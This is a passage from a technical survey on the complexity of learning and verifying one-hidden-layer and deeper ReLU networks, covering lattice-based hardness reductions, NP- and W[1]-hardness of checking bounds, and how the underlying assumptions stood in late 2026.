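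A fixed limit of five standard deviations would not be enough for the general proof, because a learner with 100 million examples would see more than 50 inputs beyond it. The proof therefore lets R grow slightly faster than γ√(log d). The probability that an input falls outside the interval then shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in d, so a polynomial number of examples will almost certainly include no such input.

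### Turning a weak learner into a CLWE solver

Now suppose that someone has an efficient weak learner for one-hidden-layer networks, which uses m examples and improves on the best constant prediction by ε. She receives a batch of pairs (x, z) and wants to know whether they come from CLWE or have random labels. Li and colleagues give her this procedure:

1. Replace every label z by φ(z) plus fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.
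2. Run the learner on m of the converted examples to get a predictor h, and cut off any predictions outside the range of φ.
3. Generate a comparison set with Gaussian inputs and uniformly random z, and convert its labels in the same way.
4. Measure the average squared error of h on the converted examples that the learner has not seen, and on the comparison set.
5. Answer "CLWE" if the error on the real examples is lower by more than ε/5, and "random" otherwise.

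If the pairs come from CLWE, the converted examples are almost indistinguishable from those of a triangle-wave network with Gaussian noise. The learner's guarantee covers that network, so with probability close to ⅔, h's error is about ε lower than that of the best constant prediction. On the comparison set, h's error is on average no lower than that of the best constant, because those labels are unrelated to the inputs. The errors of h on the two sets then differ by more than ε/5.

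If the pairs are random, the learner's guarantee does not apply, and h could be any function. But the unseen examples and the comparison set then come from the same distribution, so h has the same expected error on both. With enough examples, the measured errors differ by less than ε/5, so the answer is "random".

In the example with σ = 0.1, the triangle wave has a variance of 1/48, or about 0.0208, and the noise adds 0.01, so always predicting 0 gives an error of about 0.0308. A weak learner with ε = 0.001 only has to reduce this to 0.0298, and the procedure tests for a difference of more than 0.0002. With ten million examples in each test set, the typical sampling error is about 0.00001, so the improvement is easy to detect.

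The procedure only evaluates h, so the argument covers improper learners, as the eavesdropper's attack did for Kearns and Valiant. The argument also places no restriction on how the learner uses its examples, which is the main advance over the 2020 bounds for correlational queries.

### What the theorem states

Li and colleagues consider a learner for all one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of width k, with standard Gaussian inputs and Gaussian label noise of standard deviation σ. They prove that if a polynomial-time learner improves on the best constant prediction by ε with probability at least ⅔, then a polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves GapSVP to within some polynomial factor. The result holds when k grows faster than √(d log d), for any σ and ε that are each one over a polynomial in d.

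The network with 100 inputs and 402 neurons only illustrates the sizes involved. The theorem is asymptotic in d, so it does not establish that this particular network is hard to learn.

The polynomial gap in the reduction from GapSVP depends on the learner. It is about d divided by the standard deviation of the CLWE noise, and the proof needs smaller CLWE noise when the learner uses more examples. For a learner that uses m examples at noise σ, the gap is the larger of d·m/σ and d/ε, leaving out constants and logarithms. A learner that needs d³ examples at noise 1/d, with ε no smaller than 1/d⁴, would therefore solve GapSVP with a gap of about d⁵. The theorem relies on the conjecture that GapSVP is hard for every polynomial gap, which covers all of these cases.

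More noise does not make learning easier, because a learner that succeeds with σ = 0.1 can also be used when σ is 0.001, by first adding noise to the examples. The width condition can also be relaxed by padding each example with irrelevant Gaussian inputs. This increases d without changing the width, so the same argument gives hardness for width d^c, for any fixed c > 0. It does not cover every width that grows with d, whereas the correlational bound of Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues does.

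The secret direction w in CLWE is random, so the hardness holds for more than a few exceptional choices of w. To construct a network that is hard to learn from noisy examples, one can pick a direction at random and write down the weights. NP-hardness does not provide a way to construct one. But the theorem covers only a class that contains these triangle waves, so a learner that fails on them may still succeed on networks whose neurons point in different directions.

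Li and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm for learning a single ReLU neuron with small label noise. The problem becomes hard if the labels may be arbitrary and the learner must do nearly as well as the best-fitting ReLU. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) used a continuous version of LWE and labeled alternate layers 1 and −1. The best ReLU fits these labels only slightly better than chance, but a learner that could reliably match it would reveal the hidden layers. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) also starts from continuous LWE. In these results the labels do not come from the class being learned, whereas in the theorem of Li and colleagues a network in the class generates them, apart from the small Gaussian noise.

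### Noise smaller than any polynomial

Bruna's reduction requires the noise to be at least one over some polynomial. Li and colleagues extended the hardness result to noise as small as 2^(−d^η), for any constant η between 0 and ½, by combining Regev's reduction from GapSVP to LWE with Gupte and colleagues' reduction from LWE to CLWE. Their result applies to networks whose width grows faster than √(d^(1+η)·log d). With η = ⅓ and d = 1,000,000 inputs, the noise can be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰.

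Smaller noise weakens the conclusion about lattices because it requires a larger modulus q in LWE. The d signs of the converted secret must carry at least as much information as the original secret's n numbers modulo q, which limits n to about d^(1−η). The gap in GapSVP also rises to 2^(O(n^(η/(1−η)))). For η = ⅓, the learner would solve GapSVP in about d^(2/3) dimensions with a gap of 2^(O(√n)).

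No known polynomial-time algorithm solves GapSVP with a gap of 2^(O(n^c)) for any c below 1. Song and colleagues note that this includes the more powerful successors of LLL, which trade running time for a better gap. As η approaches ½, the gap's exponent, η/(1−η), approaches 1. When the exponent reaches 1, the gap is exponential in n, which LLL can already handle, so the reduction no longer gives evidence of hardness. The extended theorem therefore assumes more than the main theorem does, namely that GapSVP is hard even for these larger gaps.

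### How lattice reduction recovers a periodic neuron

For extremely small noise, the periodic structure that makes the problem hard becomes a weakness. Song and colleagues designed an efficient algorithm that recovers a cosine neuron from only d + 1 examples. Inverting the cosine in a label reveals how far γ(w·x) is from the nearest whole number, but not which whole number that is or on which side of it the value lies. For each example i, this gives

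γ(w·x_i) = s_i·u_i + K_i,

where the distance u_i is known, the sign s_i is 1 or −1, and K_i is an unknown whole number. If the signs and whole numbers were known, solving ordinary linear equations would give γw.

Any d + 1 inputs in d dimensions satisfy an equation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_{d+1}x_{d+1} = 0, and the coefficients λ_i are easy to compute. The same combination of the values γ(w·x_i) is also 0. Substituting s_i·u_i + K_i for each γ(w·x_i) shows that the terms s_i·λ_i·u_i + K_i·λ_i sum to 0. Only the integers s_i and K_i are unknown. Finding integers that make such a sum equal 0 is a lattice problem, and LLL can solve it if the known quantities are precise enough.

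With one input, the equation is short enough to solve by hand. Let the hidden value of γw be 2.3, and let the two inputs be 1 and 0.73. Then γ(w·x) is 2.3 and 1.679, so the labels reveal the distances 0.3 and 0.321. Because 0.73·1 − 1·0.73 = 0, the equation is

0.219·s₁ − 0.321·s₂ + 0.73·K₁ − K₂ = 0.

The solution s₁ = 1, s₂ = −1, K₁ = K₂ = 2 gives 0.219 + 0.321 + 1.46 − 2 = 0, so γw is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. If K₁ is between −90 and 90, the only other solution reverses the signs of s₁, s₂, K₁ and K₂ and gives γw = −2.3, which produces the same cosine.

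This quickly fails when there is noise. If the sum only has to be within 0.003 of zero, then s₁ = s₂ = 1, K₁ = −30 and K₂ = −22 also pass, which would make γw equal to −29.7. With more inputs, there are far more combinations of whole numbers, and many more of them give sums close to zero by chance. LLL also guarantees only a solution whose length is within an exponential factor of the shortest, so there must be no false solutions anywhere in that range.

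Song and colleagues proved that the margin is sufficient if the errors are at most exp(−(d log d)³). For 100 inputs, this means labels that are correct to more than 40 million decimal places, though the algorithm might succeed with less precision than the proof requires. If the noise is one over a polynomial in d, the labels have only on the order of log d correct digits, far too few to identify the right whole numbers.

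The algorithm uses the exact digits of individual examples, so it is not a statistical query method. The lower bounds showing that gradient descent fails on the same neurons therefore do not apply to it. The theorem covers only the cosine, but a similar attack may well work on the triangle wave, because inverting it leaves a similar ambiguity. For example, a label of 0.1 means that γ(w·x) is a whole number plus either 0.1 or 0.4. Even so, such an attack would recover only networks with this hidden periodic structure, while an efficient learner for exact labels would have to handle every network with one hidden layer.

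## 2024 to 2026: how small a network can be and still be hard to check

The reduction from 3-SAT to networks with one hidden layer works on the unit cube. Its variable terms, |x_i − ½|, are largest at the corners of the cube and keep growing outside it, so on a larger set one could no longer tell from the maximum whether the formula has a solution. In 2024, Froese and colleagues proved a more general theorem that covers every bound t and every set of inputs that contains a ball, however small, so the difficulty comes from the network rather than the shape of the set.

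### From all of space to a small ball

The proof starts with networks that have no biases,

g(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_k·max(0, w_k·x),

and asks whether g(x) is positive for any x at all. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If g is positive at u, it is also positive at u/1,000 and at u/1,000,000. A positive value anywhere in space therefore means that there are positive values as close to the origin as one likes.

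Let S be any such input set, t any bound, and z the center of a ball inside S. Define f(x) = g(x − z) + t. Shifting the input by z changes only the biases, and one extra neuron can supply the constant t, so f still has one hidden layer. If g(u) is positive for some u, shrinking u until z + u lies in the ball gives a point in S where f exceeds t. Conversely, if f exceeds t at some x in S, then g is positive at x − z. An auditor who could check whether f stays within the bound t on S could therefore decide whether g is ever positive.

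### Cut networks

To prove that this question is hard, Froese and colleagues built networks from weighted graphs. In such a graph, each pair of vertices i and j has a weight c_ij, which may be negative. The network has one input for each vertex:

f(x) = sum of c_ij·|x_i − x_j| over all pairs.

Each |x_i − x_j| takes two neurons, since it equals max(0, x_i − x_j) + max(0, x_j − x_i).

A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Suppose the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Then |x_i − x_j| is 1 for every edge between the groups and 0 for every other edge, so the network's output is the weight of the cut. Three vertices allow three cuts. The table gives their weights for two choices of (c₁₂, c₁₃, c₂₃):

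| Vertex on its own | Edges cut | Weights (2, −1, −3) | Weights (2, −3, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 13 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 12 and 23 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 13 and 23 | −4 | −6 |

The first network returns 1 at (1, 0, 0). For the second network, every cut has negative weight. But the inputs may be any real numbers, so we still have to rule out a positive output at inputs that don't correspond to cuts.

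On the input (5, 2, 0), the second network returns 2·3 − 3·5 − 3·2 = −15. These three numbers leave two gaps on the number line. The gap from 0 to 2 separates vertex 3 from the others, a cut of weight −6, and the gap from 2 to 5 separates vertex 1 from the others, a cut of weight −1. Multiplying each weight by the length of its gap and adding the results gives 2·(−6) + 3·(−1) = −15, the same output. The two calculations always agree because the distance between two of the numbers is the sum of the gaps between them. Since gap lengths are never negative, a cut network can have a positive output only if the graph has a cut of positive weight.

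Combining this with the shift gives the problem of checking whether a network exceeds a bound on a tiny set. For example, the set could be a ball of radius 0.02 around (3, 7, 4), and the bound could be 10. The first network, shifted to that center and raised by 10, returns 10.01 at (3.01, 7, 4). The second, shifted and raised the same way, stays at or below 10 everywhere.

A graph with 60 vertices has about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ cuts. A computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 18 years, and each further vertex doubles the time. A better method might avoid listing the cuts, so their number alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. If all the weights are positive, for example, every cut is positive and none needs testing. Froese and colleagues proved NP-hardness with a reduction from the densest cut problem, which asks whether a graph has a cut where more than a given fraction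 of the possible edges between the two groups are present.

For example, if the graph is the path 1–2–3–4 and the fraction is ⅔, each edge gets weight 1 and each missing edge gets weight −2. A cut then has positive weight exactly when more than ⅔ of the pairs it separates are edges. The cut with 1 and 3 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other separates four pairs, and three of them are edges, so its weight is 3 − 2 = 1. The other six cuts all have weight 0 or less. For a fraction a/b, edges get weight b − a and missing edges get weight −a, up to a common factor.

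Each neuron in a cut network has only two inputs. Two is the minimum for this kind of hardness, because a bound over a box is easy to check when each neuron has only one input.

Estimating the maximum of a cut network on the unit cube is also NP-hard, even if the estimate only has to be correct to within a factor of 1,000. The maximum is the weight of the heaviest cut, or 0 if no cut has positive weight. Such an estimate must therefore be positive if a positive cut exists and 0 otherwise.

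Even deciding whether a network's output is bounded above over all inputs is hard. Without biases, the output is either never positive or unbounded above, because scaling up the input scales up the output by the same factor. Adding biases doesn't affect whether the output is bounded, since max(0, z + b) and max(0, z) differ by at most |b|. Froese and colleagues used this reasoning to show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a one-hidden-layer network with one output is surjective, meaning that it can output every real number.

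### When different inputs give the same hidden values

Some uses of neural networks, such as generative models and inverse problems, require running a network backwards. This is possible for a hidden layer only if the layer is injective, which means that different inputs always produce different lists of neuron values. The four neurons max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂) form an injective layer, because their values always reveal both inputs. The three neurons

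max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₁)

do not. At (1, 2) and at (1.5, 2) they give the same values, 0, 2 and 0, because only the second neuron is active and it ignores x₁.

Michael Puthawala and colleagues had shown that a layer is injective exactly when, in every linear region, the active neurons' weight vectors span the whole input space. They left open how hard this condition is to check. Froese and colleagues proved that checking it is coNP-complete, even if each neuron takes at most two inputs.

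Their proof represents a neuron max(0, x_i − x_j) as an arrow from vertex i to vertex j, and fixes the value of one vertex at 0. The three neurons above become the arrows 1→2, 2→3 and 3→1, with x₃ = 0. An active neuron outputs the difference between its two vertices' values, so the active neurons determine the whole input if their arrows connect every vertex to the fixed one. Inactive arrows point from lower to higher values, so inside a linear region they cannot form a cycle. The layer is not injective exactly when removing some cycle-free set of arrows disconnects the graph. In this example, removing 1→2 and 3→1 isolates vertex 1. Froese and colleagues proved that this graph problem is NP-hard in general.

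They also found an algorithm that checks injectivity for a layer with d inputs in (d+1)^d times a polynomial number of steps, so the check is easier when the layer has few inputs. They asked whether a similar algorithm exists for checking a bound on the output, and the answer came from a problem in geometry.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a solid shape made by adding line segments. Given vectors w₁, …, w_k, it consists of all points t₁w₁ + … + t_kw_k in which every t_j is between 0 and 1. Two vectors in the plane usually give a parallelogram, and three usually give a hexagon. Three perpendicular vectors of equal length in space give a cube. The zonotope containment problem is to decide, given the vectors for two zonotopes, whether the first lies inside the second. The problem also comes up in robotics and control.

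To find how far a zonotope extends in the direction x, one maximizes t₁(w₁·x) + … + t_k(w_k·x). The best choice is t_j = 1 when w_j·x is positive and t_j = 0 otherwise, so the answer is

max(0, w₁·x) + … + max(0, w_k·x).

A one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases whose output weights are all 1 computes how far a zonotope extends in the direction of its input x. If some output weights are −1, the neurons with weight 1 define one zonotope, P, and the neurons with weight −1 define another, N. (Output weights of other sizes can be turned into 1 or −1 by rescaling the neurons' input weights.) The network's output at x is then how far P extends in the direction x minus how far N does. The output is never positive if and only if P extends no further than N in any direction. Because zonotopes are convex, this means that P lies inside N.

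For example, let N be the unit square, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let P be the segment from the origin to (1, 1). This segment is the square's diagonal, so P lies inside N and the network

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)

is never positive. If the segment ends at (1.2, 0.5) instead, it sticks out of the square on the right. The first neuron becomes max(0, 1.2x₁ + 0.5x₂), and at (1, 0) the network returns 1.2 − 1 − 0 = 0.2. The violating input is the direction in which P sticks out.

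Adrian Kulmburg and Matthias Althoff proved in 2021 that zonotope containment is coNP-hard. As Froese and colleagues acknowledge, this already implies that it is hard to decide whether a network without biases is ever positive. Cut networks give a more direct proof.

### Why few inputs do not remove the difficulty

With a fixed number of inputs, an auditor can list all the linear regions and solve a linear program in each. A network with 1,000 neurons has at most 500,501 regions with two inputs, but it can have about 2.7 × 10²³ with ten. A network with k neurons and d inputs has at most about k^d regions. For each fixed d this is polynomial in k, but the exponent grows with d.

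A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps equal to a function of d times a fixed power of the problem's size. The injectivity algorithm has this form. If checking a bound took 2^d·k² steps, a network with ten inputs and 1,000 neurons would need about a billion steps.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* gives strong evidence that no fixed-parameter algorithm exists for checking a bound on a network's output. It proves that deciding whether a one-hidden-layer network is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. W[1] is a class of problems that each come with a parameter. It is defined by the question of whether a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can be made to output 1 by switching on exactly q of its inputs. The circuits have bounded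 depth, and no path through them contains more than one gate with three or more inputs. A problem belongs to W[1] if it can be translated into this question in fixed-parameter time, with q depending only on the problem's own parameter. A problem is W[1]-hard if every problem in W[1] can be translated into it under the same conditions.

A fixed-parameter algorithm for one W[1]-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in W[1]. This class includes the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains q vertices that are all joined to one another. Trying every group of q vertices among n takes roughly n^q steps, and most complexity theorists believe that no algorithm can remove q from the exponent of n.

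Cut networks cannot establish W[1]-hardness, because they have one input for each vertex. The new proof uses only one input for each member of the clique. It starts from a version of the problem in which every vertex has one of q colors and the clique must contain one vertex of each color. The vertices are numbered, and the value of each input represents the vertex chosen from one color.

Suppose there are two red vertices, numbered 1 and 2, two green ones, numbered 4 and 8, and two blue ones, numbered 13 and 21. The edges join 1 to 4, 1 to 13, and 4 to 13. The network is a sum of two kinds of terms, each made of three neurons and each between 0 and 1:

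- For each vertex there is a narrow bump, which equals 1 when the input for that color is exactly the vertex's number and 0 when it is more than ⅛ away.
- For each edge there is a ridge, which equals 1 when the two colors' inputs add up to the sum of the edge's two numbers and 0 when their sum is more than ¼ away.

At (1, 4, 13), all three inputs match a vertex, and the sums 5, 14 and 17 all match an edge, so the output is 6. If the edge between 4 and 13 is replaced with one between 8 and 13, the sum 17 no longer matches an edge, and the output at (1, 4, 13) falls to 5. No other input gives a higher output. There are three colors and three pairs of colors, and each contributes at most 1, so an output above 5 would need all six contributions to be positive. Each input would then be within ⅛ of some vertex's number, and each sum within ¼ of the sum for that pair of vertices. The ridges are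 positive there only if all three pairs are edges, which would make the vertices a triangle, and the new graph has no such triangle.

The vertex numbers must be chosen so that no two pairs have the same sum. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, an edge between 1 and 4 would create a ridge at 5, which would also accept the pair 2 and 3 because they also sum to 5. A greedy procedure finds such numbers, and they grow no faster than the cube of the number of vertices.

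A graph with 1,000 vertices in ten colors therefore becomes a network with ten inputs, whereas a cut network would have 1,000. Replacing the biases with one more input turns the network into a pair of zonotopes, so zonotope containment is also hard in the number of dimensions. Formally, the W[1]-hard question is whether the first zonotope fails to lie inside the second. The weights are small whole numbers and each neuron has at most three inputs, so the problem remains hard even for networks with small, sparse weights. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the same paper also derives a sharper bound, that the exponent must grow in proportion to d.

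A network's Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope, limits how much a small change to the input can alter the output. Computing it exactly is also W[1]-hard for networks with one hidden layer. But it is easy to decide whether such a network returns 0 everywhere. Each neuron bends the function along an entire hyperplane, and only other neurons with the same hyperplane can cancel that bend, so the auditor can check one hyperplane at a time.

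A second hidden layer makes this easy question hard. Passing the output of a one-hidden-layer network f through one more ReLU gives a network that returns 0 everywhere exactly when f is never positive. Injectivity changes in a similar way. Consider the function

t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)),

where t is an extra input. If f(x) = 1, it returns −1 both at t = −1 and at t = 1. If f(x) is 0 or less, it rises throughout, so no two values of t give the same result. A network that outputs x together with this function is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive. With two hidden layers, deciding that a network is not injective is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so a fixed-parameter algorithm like the one for a single layer is unlikely to exist.

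### One input and four neurons per layer

With one hidden layer and a single input, checking a bound is easy, since 600 neurons divide the number line into at most 601 intervals. The September 2026 version of *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that checking becomes NP-hard, even for a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited, but the networks in its proof get wider as the underlying problem grows. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, from October 2026, shows that four neurons per layer are enough to make checking NP-hard.

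The proof encodes an assignment of truth values as one number between 0 and 1. In base 4, the digit 1 means "true" and the digit 3 means "false", so "true, false" becomes ¼ + 3/16 = 7/16. No code falls between ½ and ¾, so a ReLU network can compute the first digit by changing its output gradually across that gap. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit changes abruptly at ½ and a ReLU network's output is continuous.

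To read 7/16, the network finds that the first base-4 digit is 1, then multiplies by 4 and subtracts that digit, which leaves 3/4, whose first digit is 3. The network also puts each digit back at the end of the number, so after a full pass it has the original input again and can check the next clause.

A second number, the flag, records the result. At the start of each clause, the network divides the flag by 4 and adds ¾. When it reads a digit that satisfies the clause, it subtracts ¾, at most once per clause. For example, in the formula (v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₂), the assignment "false, true", encoded as 13/16, makes both clauses true, so the flag ends at 0. The assignment "true, false" makes only the first clause true, so the flag ends at ¾. The flag ends at 0 exactly when every clause is true, and otherwise its base-4 digits show which clauses failed.

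This works for inputs that are valid codes, and needs only three neurons per layer. But the input can be any number from 0 to 1, and the network has to reject numbers that encode nothing. The fractal gadget does this by repeatedly applying the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 for x from ¼ up to ½, 4x − 3 for x from ¾ to 1, and 1 elsewhere.

When the first digit is 1 or 3, F removes it. When it is 0 or 2, F returns 1, and every further application also returns 1. After n applications, the result is 0 exactly at the 2ⁿ valid codes. For two variables, these are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The input 7/16 goes to ¾ and then to 0, while 0.6 goes to 1 and stays there. The input 0.45 goes to 0.8 and then to 0.2. To check the clauses, the network rounds 0.45 down to the code 7/16, which fails one clause of the formula above. The final output is the number of failed clauses plus the result of the gadget, so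 0.45 gives 1 + 0.2 = 1.2.

F jumps at ¼ and ¾, so the network has to replace each jump with a very steep ramp. The ramps create some false zeros, but all of them are extremely close to shorter codes, which the rounding step completes to valid codes. If the formula is satisfiable, the output is 0 for some input; if not, it is at least ½ for every input. Of the four neurons in each layer, two do the current calculation, one stores the number not in use, and one carries the gadget's result to the end.

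The gadget is two neurons wide. Applying it fifty times takes at most 300 layers, or 600 neurons, and divides the interval from 0 to 1 into more than 10¹⁵ pieces. The same number of neurons in one hidden layer could produce at most 601. Networks of width one are easy to check at any depth, because their output only rises or only falls and their number of pieces grows in proportion to their depth. Whether networks of width two or three are hard to check is an open question when the input can be any number from 0 to 1.

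These deep networks rely on exact arithmetic. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, the construction uses ramps about 10⁻¹⁴⁸² wide. Such a number can be written with polynomially many digits, which is enough for the proof, but ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent it. An auditor could also run a real network whose only input is a standard 32-bit number between 0 and 1 on every possible value, since there are only about 1.07 billion. The constructions with one hidden layer do not depend on extreme precision. A cut network with 60 inputs can have small whole-number weights, and even if every input is 0 or 1, there are 5.8 × 10¹⁷ cuts to consider.

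## 2024 to 2026: how well the underlying assumptions have held

The proof of a conditional hardness result fails if its assumption is false. This happened to the 2014 result on intersections of halfspaces and, in October 2026, to the lower bounds that depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

| Assumption | What loses its proof if the assumption fails | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
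| P ≠ NP | Sälzer and Lange, Froese and colleagues: no efficient algorithm checks every network with one hidden layer. Blum and Rivest: none fits three threshold neurons to data | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*: no fixed-parameter algorithm checks a bound when the parameter is the number of inputs | Open |
| ETH | Sharper lower bounds on the running time of verifiers | False |
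| GapSVP on general lattices is hard for quantum computers at every polynomial gap | Li and colleagues: learning one hidden layer from Gaussian inputs and noisy labels is hard. Qian: so is learning two hidden layers from exact labels | Open |
| Lattice problems take exponential time even on quantum computers | Tiegel: learning intersections of very few halfspaces is hard | Open |
| Learning with rounding (LWR) is hard | Chen, Gollakota and colleagues: learning from exact labels is hard for one hidden layer with random bits and for two with Gaussian inputs | Open |
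| Local pseudorandom generators exist | Daniely and Vardi: learning three hidden layers from Gaussian inputs and exact labels is hard | Open |
| None | The 2020 bounds: gradient descent on squared loss and other correlational methods cannot efficiently learn every network with one hidden layer | Proved |

If P = NP, all the other assumptions in the table fail too. The learning results need GapSVP to be hard at polynomial gaps, which lie between the constant gaps, where *The Complexity of the Shortest Vector Problem* describes the problem as NP-hard, and the exponential gaps that LLL can handle. An efficient algorithm for polynomial gaps could therefore undermine the learning results without refuting P ≠ NP, and the verification results would stand.

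### The 2024 algorithm for learning with errors

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for learning with errors (LWE) with certain modulus-to-noise ratios. Combined with Regev's reduction, the algorithm would have solved GapSVP with a gap of about n^4.5 on every n-dimensional lattice. Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* that it would not quite have broken the main lattice ciphers, but that a further polynomial improvement in the gap could have.

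The new algorithm would have damaged some learning results more than others. Klivans and Sherstov's theorem needs hardness only at a gap of about n^1.5, so it would have survived. Qian's later theorem, which needs a gap of roughly n^64, would have had no support. The theorem of Li and colleagues would have survived in part, because the gap it needs depends on the learner. With a fixed noise level, a learner that uses d² examples would solve GapSVP with a gap of about d³. The new algorithm could not do that, so the theorem would still have ruled out such a learner. It would no longer have ruled out a learner that uses d⁴ examples, which corresponds to a gap of about d⁵.

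Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step of the algorithm. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, had passed on a reader's warning that earlier efficient quantum algorithms for lattice problems were either wrong or worked only in simple special cases.

In 2026 Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which Regev linked to a version of the shortest vector problem in 2004. The website PostQuantum describes the claim as unverified and notes that the algorithm breaks no standardized cipher.

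In 2025, Bai, Jangir and colleagues found a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a relative of the dihedral coset problem. "Quasi-polynomial" means roughly n^(log n) steps, which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. The result is sound but does not apply to ordinary LWE. According to PostQuantum, the algorithm needs quasi-polynomially many samples, while the known reductions from lattice problems supply only polynomially many. It also requires the modulus to be a power of two.

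### Structured and unstructured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattices that an unreleased version of its Claude model had produced. One contains a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

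In ordinary LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients. Many practical ciphers save space by using one random list for several equations. For two unknowns modulo 11, the list (2, 3) gives the left-hand sides

2s₁ − 3s₂ and 3s₁ + 2s₂.

With the secret (4, 7), these equal 9 and 4 before noise. The second pair of coefficients is the first pair with each number moved one place along and the sign changed on the number that wraps around. In the same way, a list of 256 numbers gives 256 equations, which would take 65,536 numbers if the coefficients were independent.

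The matching lattices have a symmetry that an unstructured lattice need not have. For example, the lattice generated by (2, 1) and (−1, 2) looks the same after a quarter turn, so whenever it contains (x, y) it also contains (−y, x). The lattice generated by (3, 0) and (1, 2) lacks this symmetry because it contains (3, 0) but not (0, 3). In a module lattice, the coordinates are divided into several blocks, and the shift with its change of sign acts on all the blocks at once. Each block has length n, the degree, and the number of blocks is related to the rank k.

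The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, some of whom had received the papers on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the attack's running time as n^(O(log n)) for any fixed rank k, when n is a power of two. The exponent grows polynomially with k. Anthropic told the group that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream lattice ciphers, structured or unstructured. The group regards the papers as meaningful evidence that mainstream ciphers based on unstructured lattices are secure against quantum computers.

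The attack does not break the structured schemes in use either. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fix the degree at 256 and raise the rank for more security, while the attack's advantage grows with the degree. The attack's exponent is also much larger than log₂ n, which would give 256⁸ steps, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, at degree 256. CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the most practical attacks on these standards essentially ignore the structure.

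The long-run outlook is less certain. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind the two standards. The review group expects others to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements will make real systems easier to break.

The hardness results for learning rest on unstructured lattice problems. The theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm solves GapSVP on every lattice, so an algorithm that works only on lattices with a special symmetry does not contradict it. The theorem also requires examples with independent inputs. If examples were built from structured equations, the inputs within each batch would determine one another, and the learner's guarantee would not apply.

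Keeping only one equation from each batch makes structured equations independent. Given enough batches, this turns a structured problem into ordinary LWE, so an efficient algorithm for ordinary LWE would solve both. If the structured problem is hard, then ordinary LWE is too, but the converse need not hold. The learning results don't require the structured problem to be hard.

If someone extended the attack to all lattices at the same speed, the main theorem of Li and colleagues would still hold, because a quasi-polynomial running time is longer than any polynomial one. But the assumption behind Tiegel's result, that the lattice problems take exponential time, would be false.

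### The joint statement of 5 December

Five days after the lattice papers, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected ciphers, but wrote that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

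The statement does not mention LWE, but it is mildly reassuring because an attack on ordinary LWE that worked at practical sizes would probably also threaten ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An attack that worked only at enormous sizes could still refute the conjecture about GapSVP without affecting any cipher in use.

This reassurance does not extend to the older learning results that rely on RSA or factoring, such as those of Kearns and Valiant. RSA is not a post-quantum cipher, and the companies urge a faster move to the new standards because those standards rely on different mathematics. If one of the undisclosed weaknesses concerns factoring, the assumption behind the older results could fail. The theorems about one hidden layer would be unaffected because they do not use factoring.

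### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that does better, and Anthropic released another the same month. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a formula in

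2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n)))

steps, for any fixed clause length. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes ETH, but only just. Ignoring the hidden constant, it is about 0.97n for a million variables. It falls to 0.13n only when n reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

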